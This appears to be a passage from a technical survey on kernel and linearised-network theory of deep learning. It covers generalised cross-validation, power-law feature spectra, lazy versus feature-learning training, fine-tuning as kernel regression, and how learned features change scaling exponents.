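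The resulting classifiers performed well. On CIFAR-10, regression on the gradients of a pretrained ResNet-18 had a test error of 6.7%, compared with 4.3% for fine-tuning the whole network.

To estimate the test loss, they used generalised cross-validation:

test loss ≈ training loss / [(1/n) Σ_i ρ/(ρ + μ_i)]²,

where μ_i are the n eigenvalues of ΦΦᵀ/n. The bracket is an estimate of 1 − df1/n from the training set, so this is the relation between training and test loss derived earlier. If the bracket equals 0.1, for example, the estimated test loss is 100 times the training loss.

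Wei and colleagues compared the estimates with measured test losses over a wide range of training set sizes and penalties. More than 90% of the estimates had an error of at most 0.09, in both absolute and relative terms. They were least accurate for small penalties and tended to improve as n grew. They were also accurate at the penalty with the lowest test loss, where the test loss was still much larger than the training loss.

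This is weaker evidence than a prediction made from scratch, because the formula takes the measured training loss as an input. It supports the relation between training and test loss, but it does not test the separate formula that computes test loss from the feature variances and the target.

### The weight prior fails on real labels

Wei and colleagues also tried two simpler predictors. One combines the weight prior with the measured eigenvalues. They chose σ_w² and σ² to match the observed test losses as closely as possible, which gave this predictor an advantage. The other is the norm of the fitted weights divided by √n, a quantity that appears in many theoretical bounds on test loss. The table gives the correlation of each predictor with the measured test loss:

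| Dataset and network | Cross-validation formula | Weight prior | Norm of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, untrained ResNet-18 | 0.996 | 0.080 | −0.584 |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained ResNet-18 | 0.999 | 0.977 | −0.641 |
| CIFAR-100, pretrained ResNet-34 | 0.996 | 0.846 | −0.507 |
| Flowers-102, pretrained ResNet-50 | 0.999 | 0.665 | −0.786 |
| Food-101, pretrained ResNet-101 | 0.979 | 0.718 | −0.483 |

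The norm's correlation with the test loss has the wrong sign throughout. For the untrained ResNet-18, the norm divided by √n rose with the number of examples while the test loss fell. If the labels are nearly noiseless, the minimum-norm weights are a projection of the true weights, so their norm cannot be larger than that of the true weights. Wei and colleagues conclude from the norm's rapid growth that the true weights' norm is so large that it is best to treat it as infinite.

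The weight prior predicts test loss well for one network and fails completely for another. It accounts only for the target's signal strength and noise level, but real targets also differ in how their signal is spread over the strong and weak directions.

The cross-validation formula can be used without knowing how much of the loss comes from noise. Wei and colleagues show that noise and a complicated target are interchangeable in high dimensions. If the labels contain noise ε, one can treat √t·ε as an extra feature with true weight 1/√t, which makes the labels an exact linear function of the features. As t shrinks to zero, the extra feature becomes too weak for ridge regression to use, and the fit approaches the original one. The noisy problem is therefore a limit of noiseless problems whose true weights grow without bound.

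### Predictions for wide networks

Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, predicted the test loss without using the training loss. They put the eigenvalues of the tangent kernel and the target's weight along each eigenvector into the formulas for κ and the test loss. For image data, they approximated the eigenvalues and weights numerically from a large sample.

Simon and colleagues compared their predictions with regression on the tangent kernel and with trained networks that had four hidden layers of 500 units each. The tasks included distinguishing two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 images, and learning simple functions on a circle, a sphere and the corners of a high-dimensional cube. The predictions closely matched both the regressions and the networks, and in one experiment they remained accurate for networks only 20 units wide. These results support both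 claims, but only for small problems and fully connected networks. For larger datasets and other architectures, Simon and colleagues point to the experiments of Wei and colleagues, which test only the first claim.

They also proved that the earlier rule that learnabilities add up to n when there is no penalty is exact for any features and any complete set of orthogonal target functions. This is because the sum is the trace of Φ⁺Φ, a projection onto n dimensions. No kernel can therefore learn every function well from few examples. In an experiment on a circle of ten points, the sum was exactly n for kernel regression and approximately n for wide networks.

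The formulas also explain an odd result from earlier experiments with kernels, in which the first few training examples raised the test loss. If the target depends only on direction i and there is no noise or penalty, this happens when

λ_i < Σ_j λ_j² / (2Σ_j λ_j).

For a power-law spectrum with α = 1, the right-hand side is 0.33, so the condition holds for every direction except the first. The model initially fits the labels using stronger features, and this adds more error than the model removes by learning a little about direction i. Unlike double descent, the effect does not require a finite number of features.

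Simon and colleagues used the same formulas to explain the "deep bootstrap", a pattern that Nakkiran and others reported in 2020. Until a network has fitted its training set, its test error after a given number of steps hardly depends on the size of that set. As before, training time t is treated as a ridge penalty of 1/t, and κ₀ is the effective ridge without a penalty. When t is much smaller than 1/κ₀, κ is close to 1/t for every training set size n, so the test loss hardly depends on n. When t is much larger than 1/κ₀, κ stays near κ₀ and only more data can reduce the loss. In kernel regression on MNIST, the test loss curves for different training set sizes separated at about t = 1/κ₀, as predicted, and looked much like those of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

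### Why only the covariance may matter

These successes need an explanation, since the features of a real network are not independent Gaussians. Gaussian universality, the hypothesis that Hastie and colleagues use, would explain them, because it implies that only the covariance of the features matters. The argument for it starts with the feature vector φ of one training example and a matrix A computed from the others. The example affects the fit through quantities of the form φᵀAφ, which determine its leverage. For any distribution with mean zero and covariance Σ, the average of φᵀAφ is Tr(AΣ). If φᵀAφ is also nearly the same for every example, one can replace it with this average, so the distribution of the features matters only through Σ.

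In high dimensions, φᵀAφ sums contributions from many directions, and their random variations largely cancel. The relevant A is roughly proportional to (Σ + κI)⁻¹, which prevents a few strong directions from dominating the sum. For Gaussian features, the standard deviation of φᵀAφ is then about √(2df2)/df1 times its average. In the power-law model with α = 1 and no penalty, this ratio is 1/√n, or 10% for 100 examples. The size of the variation therefore depends more on the number of directions being fitted than on the total number of features.

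The argument fails if the lengths of the feature vectors vary too much. Suppose each example is a standard Gaussian vector multiplied by either 0 or √2, with equal probability. The covariance is still the identity matrix. With 40 examples and 20 features, the Gaussian formula gives 1.05σ² for the test loss added by fitting noise. But about half of the examples are zero vectors, so the model has about 20 useful examples for 20 features, which puts it at the interpolation threshold, where the expected test loss is infinite. Rosset and Tibshirani's simulations with heavy-tailed features showed a milder form of the same problem.

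Wei and colleagues replaced the assumption of Gaussian features with a more general one from random matrix theory:

ρ(Σ̂ + ρI)⁻¹ ≈ κ(Σ + κI)⁻¹.

When both sides are applied to the true weights, the left-hand side gives the part of the weights that ridge regression fails to learn from the training set, and the right-hand side gives the part it would fail to learn from unlimited data with penalty κ. They proved that if this approximation holds, the error of the cross-validation estimate falls roughly as 1/√n for a fixed penalty.

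Mathematicians have proved the approximation for features that are linear combinations of independent variables, and they expect it to hold more widely. Wei and colleagues could not check it directly on networks because Σ is unknown, so they checked that its measurable consequences agreed with one another. Their theorem also does not cover penalties that shrink as 1/n, as useful ones often do, because the existing mathematics requires the penalty to stay bounded away from zero.

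### Starting from the raw data

Even if only the covariance of the features matters, one still needs to know it. In *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics*, Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) derive the kernel's eigenvalues from the covariance of the inputs instead of measuring the covariance of the features. Their method applies to kernels that do not change when all inputs are rotated together, including the tangent kernels of fully connected networks.

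Let γ_i be the variance of the inputs along their i-th principal direction, and let z_i be the input's coordinate in that direction, rescaled to variance 1. Karkada and colleagues propose that the eigenvectors of the kernel correspond to Hermite polynomials in the z_i, which are the polynomials that are uncorrelated for Gaussian data. The first three in one variable are 1, z and (z² − 1)/√2. A polynomial that has degree a_i in each z_i, and total degree ℓ, has the eigenvalue

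λ = c_ℓ · γ_1^(a_1) · γ_2^(a_2) ⋯,

where c_ℓ depends only on the kernel and the typical length of an input. For example, if γ_1 = 0.2, γ_2 = 0.01 and every c_ℓ is 1, the quadratic polynomial in z_1 has the eigenvalue 0.04. It is stronger than the linear feature z_2, whose eigenvalue is 0.01, so the model learns it from fewer examples.

In the simplest case, with a single Gaussian input x and a kernel much wider than the data, the kernel's features are approximately multiples of 1, x, x² and so on, each with a much smaller variance than the one before. The strongest direction is the constant, and the next is x. The third is x² minus its overlap with the constant, which is the second Hermite polynomial. Karkada and colleagues proved the formula for Gaussian inputs in two limits of this kind.

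They then applied it to CIFAR-5M, ImageNet and SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. Besides the covariance of the images, they needed the target's weight on each polynomial, which they estimated from labelled examples. Real images are not exactly Gaussian, so the polynomials overlap slightly, and a naive estimate would count some of the signal twice. To avoid this, they removed the overlaps one polynomial at a time. Without constructing a kernel matrix, they accurately predicted how test loss fell with n for tasks such as separating vehicles from animals or even numbers from odd ones. For polynomial targets on ImageNet, they also predicted the number of examples needed to reach a given loss.

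The method requires that the coefficients c_ℓ not grow too fast with ℓ, so a Gaussian kernel must be wide. For the Laplace kernel and the tangent kernel of ReLU networks, the inputs must also have nearly equal lengths, which requires a high effective input dimension, (Σγ_i)²/Σγ_i². Karkada and colleagues found that a value of at least 20 was usually enough for the Laplace kernel, but CIFAR-5M had only about 9. In some experiments with other datasets, they raised the effective dimension by partly evening out the variances and rescaled every image to the same length, so those tests did not use entirely raw images.

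The third requirement is that the inputs be close enough to Gaussian. The predicted eigenvalues and eigenvectors were less accurate for simpler data, worsening from CIFAR to SVHN to MNIST, and further on a table of mushroom characteristics. But Simon and colleagues had predicted the test loss on MNIST well from measured kernel eigenvalues. So on MNIST, predicting the spectrum from the inputs fails, but predicting the loss from the spectrum may still work. Predicting the loss this way formally assumes independent Gaussian features. Karkada and colleagues stress that no realistic kernel satisfies this assumption, but that the errors in the loss formulas are still small even for modest n.

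### Measuring a power law

The power-law formulas also require eigenvalues that fall as i^−(1+α). The usual check, plotting the eigenvalues of a sample covariance matrix against their rank on logarithmic axes and looking for a straight line, can mislead because sample eigenvalues differ systematically from the true ones. If all true eigenvalues equal 1 and there are five times as many examples as features, the sample eigenvalues still range from about 0.31 to 2.09. When Wei and colleagues computed the spectrum of a pretrained ResNet-34 kernel from different numbers of CIFAR-100 images, the curves shifted with the sample size, and no single curve showed the true trend.

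The blog post *Does Natural Data Really Have a Power-Law Spectrum?* makes a stricter comparison. Its author calculated the whole distribution of sample eigenvalues that a true power law would produce for a given ratio of features to examples, and then compared it with real data:

| Data | Fitted exponent 1 + α | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 pixels | no clear value | very poor |
| CIFAR-10, 10,000 random ReLU features | 1.22 | good, except at the smallest eigenvalues |
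| MNIST, 10,000 random ReLU features | no clear value | poor |
| WikiText-2 tokens, ReLU features | about 1 | good, with some deviations |

The eigenvalues of the CIFAR-10 pixels follow a power law only over the first part of their range and then fall more quickly. The ReLU features fit much better, which supports Maloney and colleagues' finding that a nonlinear layer extends the power law. MNIST fits poorly even after the nonlinear layer. Its images have 784 pixels, but their covariance matrix has a rank of only about 711.

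Where the power law fits, the number of eigenvalues rises and falls around the prediction in waves. For CIFAR-10, one wave spans about a factor of ten in eigenvalue. The author speculates that the waves may reflect a hierarchical structure in the data. The waves' effect on test loss is unknown.

The text result is also limited. Each example from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, was a single token (a word or part of a word), so the spectrum does not reflect word order. An exponent of 1 also corresponds to α = 0, where the power-law solution does not apply without a cutoff.

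### Exponents of real networks' kernels

Wei and colleagues estimated α from the pseudoinverse to avoid fitting a line to sample eigenvalues. Since ‖Φ⁺‖² grows as n^(1+α), plotting ‖Φ⁺‖²/n against training set size n on logarithmic axes gives a line of slope α. A similar calculation that includes the labels shows how the target's squared weights change with rank i. If the squared weights grow as i^g, the signal falls as i^−(1+α−g), and the test loss with a tuned penalty and noiseless labels should fall as n^−(α−g). The weight prior corresponds to g = 0.

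| Dataset and network | α | g | Predicted loss exponent | Measured loss exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, untrained ResNet-18 | 0.657 | 0.462 | 0.195 | 0.166 |
| Fashion-MNIST, pretrained ResNet-18 | 0.353 | 0.149 | 0.204 | 0.188 |
| CIFAR-10, untrained ResNet-18 | 0.535 | 0.468 | 0.066 | 0.059 |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained ResNet-18 | 0.270 | 0.089 | 0.181 | 0.162 |
| CIFAR-100, untrained ResNet-34 | 0.482 | 0.466 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
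| CIFAR-100, pretrained ResNet-34 | 0.257 | 0.128 | 0.128 | 0.124 |
| Food-101, pretrained ResNet-101 | 0.200 | 0.113 | 0.087 | 0.099 |

Wei and colleagues also print a measured exponent of 0.985 for Food-101, but this appears to be a misprint.

The predictions are close for every network, so power laws for the features and the target describe these kernels well over the measured range. In every case g is positive, so the target depends more on weak directions than it would under the weight prior.

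In the table, the pretrained network's eigenvalues fall more slowly than the untrained network's, so its variance is spread over more directions, although the usual explanation of why pretraining helps would lead one to expect fewer. The pretrained network still learns faster from new data because its stronger directions suit the task better. On CIFAR-10, the loss exponent rises from 0.059 without pretraining to 0.162 with it. If these power laws continued indefinitely, halving the loss would take about 126,000 times as much data with the untrained features and about 72 times as much with the pretrained ones. Under the weight prior, the ranking would be reversed, because the loss exponent would equal α, which is larger for the untrained network.

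### How the spectrum changes with scale

All of these regressions use a fixed kernel. Nikolaou, Krippendorf and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Scaling Curves*, tracked the tangent kernel as networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They measured its trace, which gives the total size of the gradients, and its effective rank. The effective rank is exp(−Σ_k p_k ln p_k), where p_k is the k-th eigenvalue divided by the trace. It equals m if m eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero.

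Nikolaou and colleagues first widened the networks while keeping a small training set, then enlarged the training set while keeping a small network. In both cases the test loss fell as a power law with an exponent of about 0.5. At the point of lowest test loss, however, the kernels of wider networks generally had a higher effective rank, while those of networks with more training data had a lower one. They suggest that a small network with plenty of data does best by discarding the less useful directions.

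Because the kernel was computed on test images, its spectrum would not depend on the size of the training set if the features were fixed. The fall in effective rank must therefore come from changes during training. The result also shows that one cannot infer the kernel's spectrum from the loss exponent alone.

For larger models, computing the whole kernel is too expensive. Nikolaou, Scheunemann and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Reach*, instead track a single number, the spectral position. For squared error, let r be the vector of prediction errors and K the kernel matrix. The spectral position is then

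rᵀKr / (‖r‖² Tr K),

the average share of the trace held by the directions in which the model still has errors. If all remaining errors lie along an eigenvector with 1% of the trace, the spectral position is 0.01. The numerator is proportional to the squared length of the loss gradient, so one can compute this number from the gradients of individual examples. This less than doubled the cost of training.

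Nikolaou and colleagues measured the spectral position in language models trained on short stories and in models that predicted the next pixel of CIFAR-5M images. It fell during training, and larger models reached lower values. Linear theory predicts the fall during training, because gradient descent fits the strong directions first. But training with a fixed kernel slows as the remaining directions become weaker. In the networks, the gradients grew as training moved into weak directions, which kept the loss falling after models with frozen features had stalled.

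## Networks that learn their features

A network's tangent kernel stays fixed only if training hardly changes the gradients of the network's output. When the kernel is fixed, the linear theory describes both the network and a regression on its gradients. Otherwise the features adapt to the task, and the network may need far fewer examples than a regression on its initial features.

### When training stays close to the linearisation

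Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, call training lazy if the model behaves like its linearisation throughout. To find out when this happens, they compared two effects of a small gradient step. Let f be the vector of outputs on the training set, Df its first derivatives with respect to the parameters, and D²f its second derivatives. A step of size η reduces the squared error by a fraction of order η‖Df‖². It changes the derivatives Df by a fraction of at most about η‖f − y‖‖D²f‖. Training is lazy if the loss falls much faster than the derivatives change, which is the case if, at the start of training,

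‖f − y‖ · ‖D²f‖ / ‖Df‖² is much less than 1.

Multiplying the output by a constant c multiplies both derivatives by c, so the ratio falls as 1/c if the initial output is zero. For example, suppose a model with two parameters has the output c(uv − 1), starts at u = v = 1, and is trained to fit the label 1. Training ends when uv = 1 + 1/c. The derivatives of the output are cv and cu, so they change by the same fraction as the parameters. With c = 30, both parameters end at 1.017 and the derivatives change by 1.7%. With c = 0.1, the parameters end at 3.32 and the derivatives more than triple.

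Width affects the same ratio. If the output is a sum over N hidden units multiplied by 1/√N, each unit has to change by only about 1/√N to move the output by 1, which is 0.01 for 10,000 units. If the prefactor is 1/N instead, each unit has to change by an amount of order 1 at any width. In the infinite-width limit, the 1/√N prefactor therefore gives a fixed kernel, while with 1/N the features keep changing. In their 2026 review, Simon and colleagues call it widely accepted that infinitely wide networks can learn features.

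Laziness therefore depends on scale and does not require overparameterisation. Chizat and colleagues proved that a model with fewer parameters than examples can be lazy, and may then converge to a local minimum with a higher loss than it could otherwise reach.

### One network, two behaviours

Chizat and colleagues illustrated both regimes by varying the size of the initial weights in a small ReLU network that learned to imitate a network with three hidden units. In a two-layer ReLU network without biases, doubling every weight quadruples the output, so scaling the initial weights works like an output multiplier. Simon and colleagues repeated the experiment with an explicit multiplier, using 200 hidden units and two-dimensional inputs. With a multiplier of 0.1, the weights grew and turned towards the directions of the three target units, while with a multiplier of 30 they barely moved, although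 the loss fell.

Another version of the original experiment used 100-dimensional inputs, 50 hidden units and 1,000 examples. Test loss rose with the size of the initial weights until it levelled off at the test loss of the linearised model. Stopping training at the best moment did not remove the difference.

Comparing multipliers fairly also requires adjusting the training. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) recommends subtracting the network's initial output and dividing the learning rate by c². The output then changes at the same initial speed for every c.

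Chizat and colleagues tested image classifiers on CIFAR-10 in a similar way. As they raised the multiplier of a standard convolutional network, VGG-11, its test accuracy dropped and then levelled off. They also trained wider networks with a multiplier of 10 million:

| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wide VGG-11, standard | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| Wide VGG-11, linearised | 61.0% | 61.7% |
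| Wide ResNet, standard | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| Wide ResNet, linearised | 55.0% | 56.7% |

Fixing the features hurts performance less than these numbers suggest. The linearised networks came nowhere near fitting their training set, because many of their feature directions were so weak that gradient descent hardly learned them. A different linear method with random features had reached 84.2%. Wei and colleagues had earlier found a much smaller gap when they solved the regression directly and used pretrained networks.

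### Fine-tuning is often nearly linear

Fine-tuning continues the training of a pretrained model on a new task, usually with few examples. If the model already does the task fairly well, the distance ‖f − y‖ is small from the start, and the ratio above suggests that training should be lazy.

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested this on RoBERTa-base, a language model that fills in missing words. They used 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class. A prompt turned each task into filling in a blank. To classify a film review, for instance, the model had to choose between words such as "great" and "terrible". They then compared fine-tuning with regression on the gradients of the pretrained model. With 64 examples per class, the accuracies included:

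| Task | Fine-tuning | Kernel regression |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| Subjective or objective (Subj) | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| Does one sentence imply another? (RTE) | 68.9% | 66.5% |
| Does one sentence imply another? (SNLI) | 77.3% | 65.5% |
| Type of question (TREC) | 93.2% | 77.8% |

Similar accuracy does not prove that the network is lazy, so Malladi and colleagues also measured two properties directly. The linearised model, evaluated at the fine-tuned parameters, had to recover at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and the average relative change in the kernel's entries had to be below 2. The kernel consistently reached at least 90% of fine-tuning's performance on 12 of the 14 tasks, and eight of those tasks also met the other two criteria. The researchers chose these thresholds by hand, and the thresholds are lenient, since a kernel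 whose entries had all doubled would still count as fixed.

On tasks where the kernel trailed fine-tuning by only 3 percentage points with a prompt, it trailed by up to 16 when a new output layer replaced the prompt. Malladi and colleagues proved that a wide pretrained network trains lazily if a suitable prompt makes its initial errors vanish as its width grows. This could explain the kernel's failures on tasks such as TREC, where the prompt was just a colon, which tells the model little about the task. But it does not explain why the kernel did poorly on SNLI, where the pretrained model was already much better than chance.

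The linear theory can also hold when the kernel changes. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) found that a language model's kernel changes in size during fine-tuning but keeps nearly the same directions. If the kernel at time t is s(t) times the initial kernel, the outputs follow the same path as with a fixed kernel, but at a different speed. Without a penalty or early stopping, training then reaches the same solution.

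According to *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), Ren and Sutherland tested a similar condition and found that the relative influence of one example on the model's outputs for others stays roughly stable during fine-tuning. This condition is weaker than a constant kernel but enough to reason about the side effects of training on one example. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) analyses learning dynamics to explain why training a model to prefer one answer over another can make both answers less likely.

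### Networks improve faster with data than their kernels

Training from random weights is a harder test, because the initial features know nothing about the task. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, compared a convolutional network with its own tangent kernels at many training set sizes. The task was to tell dogs from horses in CIFAR-5M. They scaled the network so that it would match its kernel at infinite width, and trained the network and the kernels with the same optimiser and squared error. Test classification error fell as a power of n:

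| Model | Exponent | Increase in data that halves the error |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.307 | 10-fold |
| Tangent kernel at infinite width | 0.213 | 26-fold |
| Tangent kernel of the initial network | 0.185 | 42-fold |

A difference in exponents matters more than a difference of a few points in accuracy, because the relative gap keeps widening as data is added. The result also held at other widths and learning rates. Networks a quarter as wide and 16 times as wide had exponents of 0.276 and 0.279. A learning rate ten times lower gave 0.262, and one three times higher gave 0.333.

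A network and its kernel agree at infinite width, so a network that outperforms its kernel should eventually get worse as its width grows. Vyas and colleagues found that, with 4,000 training images, the network's error first fell with width and then rose towards that of the infinite-width kernel. The equivalence requires the width to be much larger than the number of examples, but practical networks are usually trained on far more examples than they have units per layer.

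To find out what the network had gained during training, they extracted its kernel after training on n images and fitted it to the same n images. The kernel performed about as well as the network, so a regression on fixed features can account for the final performance once the network has been trained to obtain those features. But a kernel from one fixed training set did not match the network's scaling. Kernels extracted after training on 16,000 and 64,000 images had exponents of only 0.103 and 0.097. The kernel from the larger set had the lower error, so the features keep improving with data.

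Vyas and colleagues found that the kernel barely improved for about half a pass through the data, and then improved steadily. The kernel's test error followed a nearly straight line on logarithmic axes until the network had almost fitted its training set. Earlier work had suggested that the kernel changes quickly in the first few passes and then settles.

### A target with one hidden direction

A simple target shows why fixed features can need so many examples. Suppose the inputs x have 100 independent standard Gaussian entries, and the label is max(0, uᵀx), where u is an unknown direction of length 1. This target is a single ReLU unit. One can split it into uncorrelated polynomials of increasing degree:

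| Degree | Independent polynomials of this degree | Share of the target's variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 73.3% |
| 2 | 5,050 | 23.3% |
| 3 | 171,700 | 0% |
| 4 | 4,421,275 | 1.9% |
| 5 and above | over 90 million | 1.4% |

Kernel regression predicts with a weighted sum of n functions K(x, x_i), one for each training input x_i. These functions do not depend on the labels, so they cannot single out the target's direction u and must cover every direction it might take. With 1,000 examples, it is most efficient to use 101 of the 1,000 functions for the constant and linear parts. The other 899 can then capture only about 18% of the quadratic part. Averaged over possible directions u, every fixed kernel therefore misses at least 22% of the target's variance. With 10,000 examples, this lower bound falls to about 3%, but halving that would take millions of examples.

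A network can instead turn its hidden weights towards u. The gradient for a hidden unit's input weights is similar to the average of yx over the training set. This average tends to u/2 as n grows, and with 1,000 examples it typically points within about 24 degrees of u, so training moves the weights partly along u. Once they point that way, the network only has to learn a function of one variable. For a target with no linear part, such as (uᵀx)², the average of yx tends to zero, and the first training steps help much less.

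In *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020) report earlier results for targets of this kind in d dimensions. A network with one hidden unit learns such a target from about d log d examples. The test error of the corresponding kernel stays above a fixed level whenever the number of examples grows only as a power of d.

They then explained why kernels nevertheless do well on some image datasets. In their model, the target depends on only d₀ of the d input directions, and the inputs vary r times as much along those directions as along the others. For smooth kernels that do not change when all inputs are rotated together, the amount of data needed depends on the effective dimension

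d_eff = max(d₀, d/r²).

Learning the degree-ℓ part of the target takes on the order of d_eff^ℓ examples, and no bounded ridge penalty changes this. With d = 1,024 and d₀ = 16, a quadratic target takes on the order of a million examples if r = 1, but only a few hundred if r = 8. When r = 8, the kernel does about as well as if it were given the relevant directions in advance.

The best network of a given width approximates the target equally well for every r, but training is not guaranteed to find that network. In simulations with these dimensions, trained networks had much lower test error than kernels. Their error depended less on r, though it also rose somewhat as r fell.

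Ghorbani and colleagues compared networks and kernels on Fashion-MNIST, where the two have similar accuracy. Most of the variation in these images is in coarse patterns, which also determine most of the labels. When the researchers added fine-grained noise to all images, the kernels lost accuracy much faster than the networks. The same happened when they replaced the coarse patterns with noise, so that the label depended on the fine detail. So kernels are competitive when the directions in which inputs vary most are also the ones that matter for the task.

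### A solvable model of features that grow

These examples show that learned features can help, but they don't provide a general formula. Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, derived one by adding a second trainable layer to the linear model. The first layer mixes the features of the initial kernel, and the second fits a weight to each mixture. If only the second layer trains, the model reduces to Maloney and colleagues' regression on random mixtures. Every training step uses fresh examples, so training for longer also means using more data.

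Suppose the feature variances fall as i^−(1+α) and the signal as i^−b, and let

β = (b − 1)/(1 + α).

With fixed features and unlimited parameters, the test loss falls with training time as t^−β. When both layers train, the exponent becomes 2β/(1 + β) if β is below 1, and stays at β otherwise. The exponent nearly doubles when β is small.

A rough calculation explains the formula. In a two-layer linear model, the kernel grows roughly in proportion to the norm of the fitted weights, because each layer's gradient is proportional to the other layer. A larger kernel speeds up learning. Let T be the time a fixed kernel would need to reach the loss that the model reaches at time t. If β is below 1, the squared norm of the weights grows as T^(1−β), so the norm grows as T^((1−β)/2). If T increases at a rate proportional to this norm, then T grows as t^(2/(1+β)), and the loss T^(−β) falls as t^(−2β/(1+β)).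 If β is above 1, the true weights have a finite norm, so the kernel stops growing and training speeds up only by a constant factor.

Bordelon and colleagues call targets with β below 1 hard. This boundary is at b = 2 + α, whereas Bordelon and Mori placed theirs at b = 1 + α. The weight prior gives β = α/(1 + α), so it always falls in the class where feature learning helps:

| α | Exponent, fixed features | Exponent, learned features | Training time to halve the loss, fixed | Training time to halve the loss, learned |
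|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 2,048-fold | 64-fold |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 8-fold | 4-fold |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 4-fold | 2.8-fold |

The image classifiers for which Wei and colleagues measured exponents all belong to this class too. Bordelon and colleagues found the predicted pattern in experiments with nonlinear networks on a circle and convolutional networks on images. The mechanism also fits the language models that Nikolaou and colleagues studied, whose gradients grew as training moved into weaker directions.

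In this model, learning features does not change how the loss falls as the number of parameters grows. This is partly because the model is designed so that its first layer can strengthen or weaken its initial mixtures but cannot create new ones. Without this restriction, a model with a single mixture could fit the whole target, so the loss would not depend on the model's size.

### Networks that select features

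Defilippis, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks*, solved two models in which training selects features. In a diagonal network, the output is a sum of a_i v_i x_i over the inputs, up to a constant factor. It can express exactly the same functions as linear regression with weights θ_i = a_i v_i, but weight decay affects it differently. For a given θ_i, the penalty a_i² + v_i² is smallest when a_i and v_i are equal in size, where it equals 2|θ_i|. Weight decay on both layers thus penalises the absolute values of the regression weights instead of their squares. Linear regression with this penalty is called the LASSO, and it sets small weights to exactly zero.

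Suppose the d inputs are independent Gaussians of equal variance, the labels are noisy, and the squared true weights fall as i^−b in some unknown order. Ridge regression then misses at least a share 1 − n/d of the signal, which is 90% for 1,000 examples and 10,000 inputs. With a well-chosen penalty, the diagonal network's loss above σ² falls as

n^−(b−1)/b,

apart from logarithmic factors, even when n is far below d. For b = 2, this is 1/√n. By the earlier balance between missed signal and noise, a modeller who knew the order of the inputs would reach the same rate by fitting only the most useful ones. The diagonal network does nearly as well without being told which inputs matter.

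The second model is a wide network whose hidden units square their inputs. A d-by-d matrix determines its output, and weight decay penalises the sum of the matrix's eigenvalues, which favours a few directions in input space. The loss follows the same law with n/d in place of n. The network therefore starts to learn once n exceeds d, whereas regression on all products of two inputs needs on the order of d² examples.

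Both models still have a double-descent peak if the penalty is too small, at n ≈ d for the diagonal network and n ≈ d² for the quadratic one. A tuned penalty removes the peak. In the trained quadratic network, learned directions appear as a few large eigenvalues and fitted noise as a broad group of small ones. As n grows, the network learns more directions, but near the peak the fitted noise grows faster.

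The results describe the global minimum of the penalised loss, which gradient descent might not reach, and they assume inputs with equal variance. The derivation also uses formulas outside the range where they have been proved. Simulations with up to 800 inputs agreed closely with the predictions.

### Competing views and how to test them

Simon and colleagues value the linearised network as physicists value the hydrogen atom, because it can be solved completely and used to understand harder cases. It shows how a network's architecture determines which functions it learns easily, and it reproduces double descent and power-law improvement. But they call it unrealistic in important ways, because it leaves out feature learning and the optimisation problems of real networks. They add that each solvable nonlinear model captures only part of deep learning, and that no general framework connects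 these models.

Chizat and colleagues doubt that lazy training explains why networks succeed on difficult high-dimensional tasks, and think feature selection still needs a theory. Vyas and colleagues regard the tangent kernel as a good starting point, but say it doesn't capture how networks improve with more data. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* uses other theories for networks whose features change, and notes that whether the transition from lazy training to feature learning is sharp depends on the model.

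Vaintrob proposes a third view in *On the surprising effectiveness of linear regression as a toy model*. A network may be far from linear as a whole while its training splits into many small problems that are each close to linear regression. The argument has four assumptions:

- The network's internal features lie in many separate low-dimensional spaces.
- The data are fairly smooth within each space.
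- The target is nearly linear over small regions.
- Many weight updates affect only a small cluster of similar inputs.

If so, a collection of different linear regressions, at several levels of detail, should describe a network better than a single one. Vaintrob is more confident in the assumptions than in the conclusion, and says the model may be wrong. One reply points out that hierarchical data poses a difficulty, because linear regression does not fully describe even a simple mixture of several Gaussians.

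Scaling exponents could distinguish between the first two views. One can calculate β before training from the spectrum of the initial kernel and the target. Wei and colleagues' measured exponents give β ≈ 0.044 for an untrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. With fresh examples at every step, the loss should fall as t^−0.044 if the features are fixed, and as t^−0.084 if training only strengthens existing features. If the loss falls clearly faster than either, that would mean the network creates useful features that the initial kernel lacks.

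It is unclear whether fine-tuning remains nearly linear with more data. Malladi and colleagues found mixed results. When they increased the number of examples per class from 16 to 64, the kernel's gap behind fine-tuning grew from 8 to 12 percentage points on SNLI but shrank from 24 to 15 on TREC. Experiments with thousands of examples per class could show whether fine-tuned models also improve faster than their kernels.

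To test Vaintrob's conjecture, one would instead use the tangent kernel to measure how much an update on one example affects the network's outputs on others. If the conjecture is right, most of this influence should fall on small clusters of inputs, and separate regressions within those clusters should predict the network's test loss better than one regression on all the data. If updates affect most inputs about equally, the fourth assumption fails.
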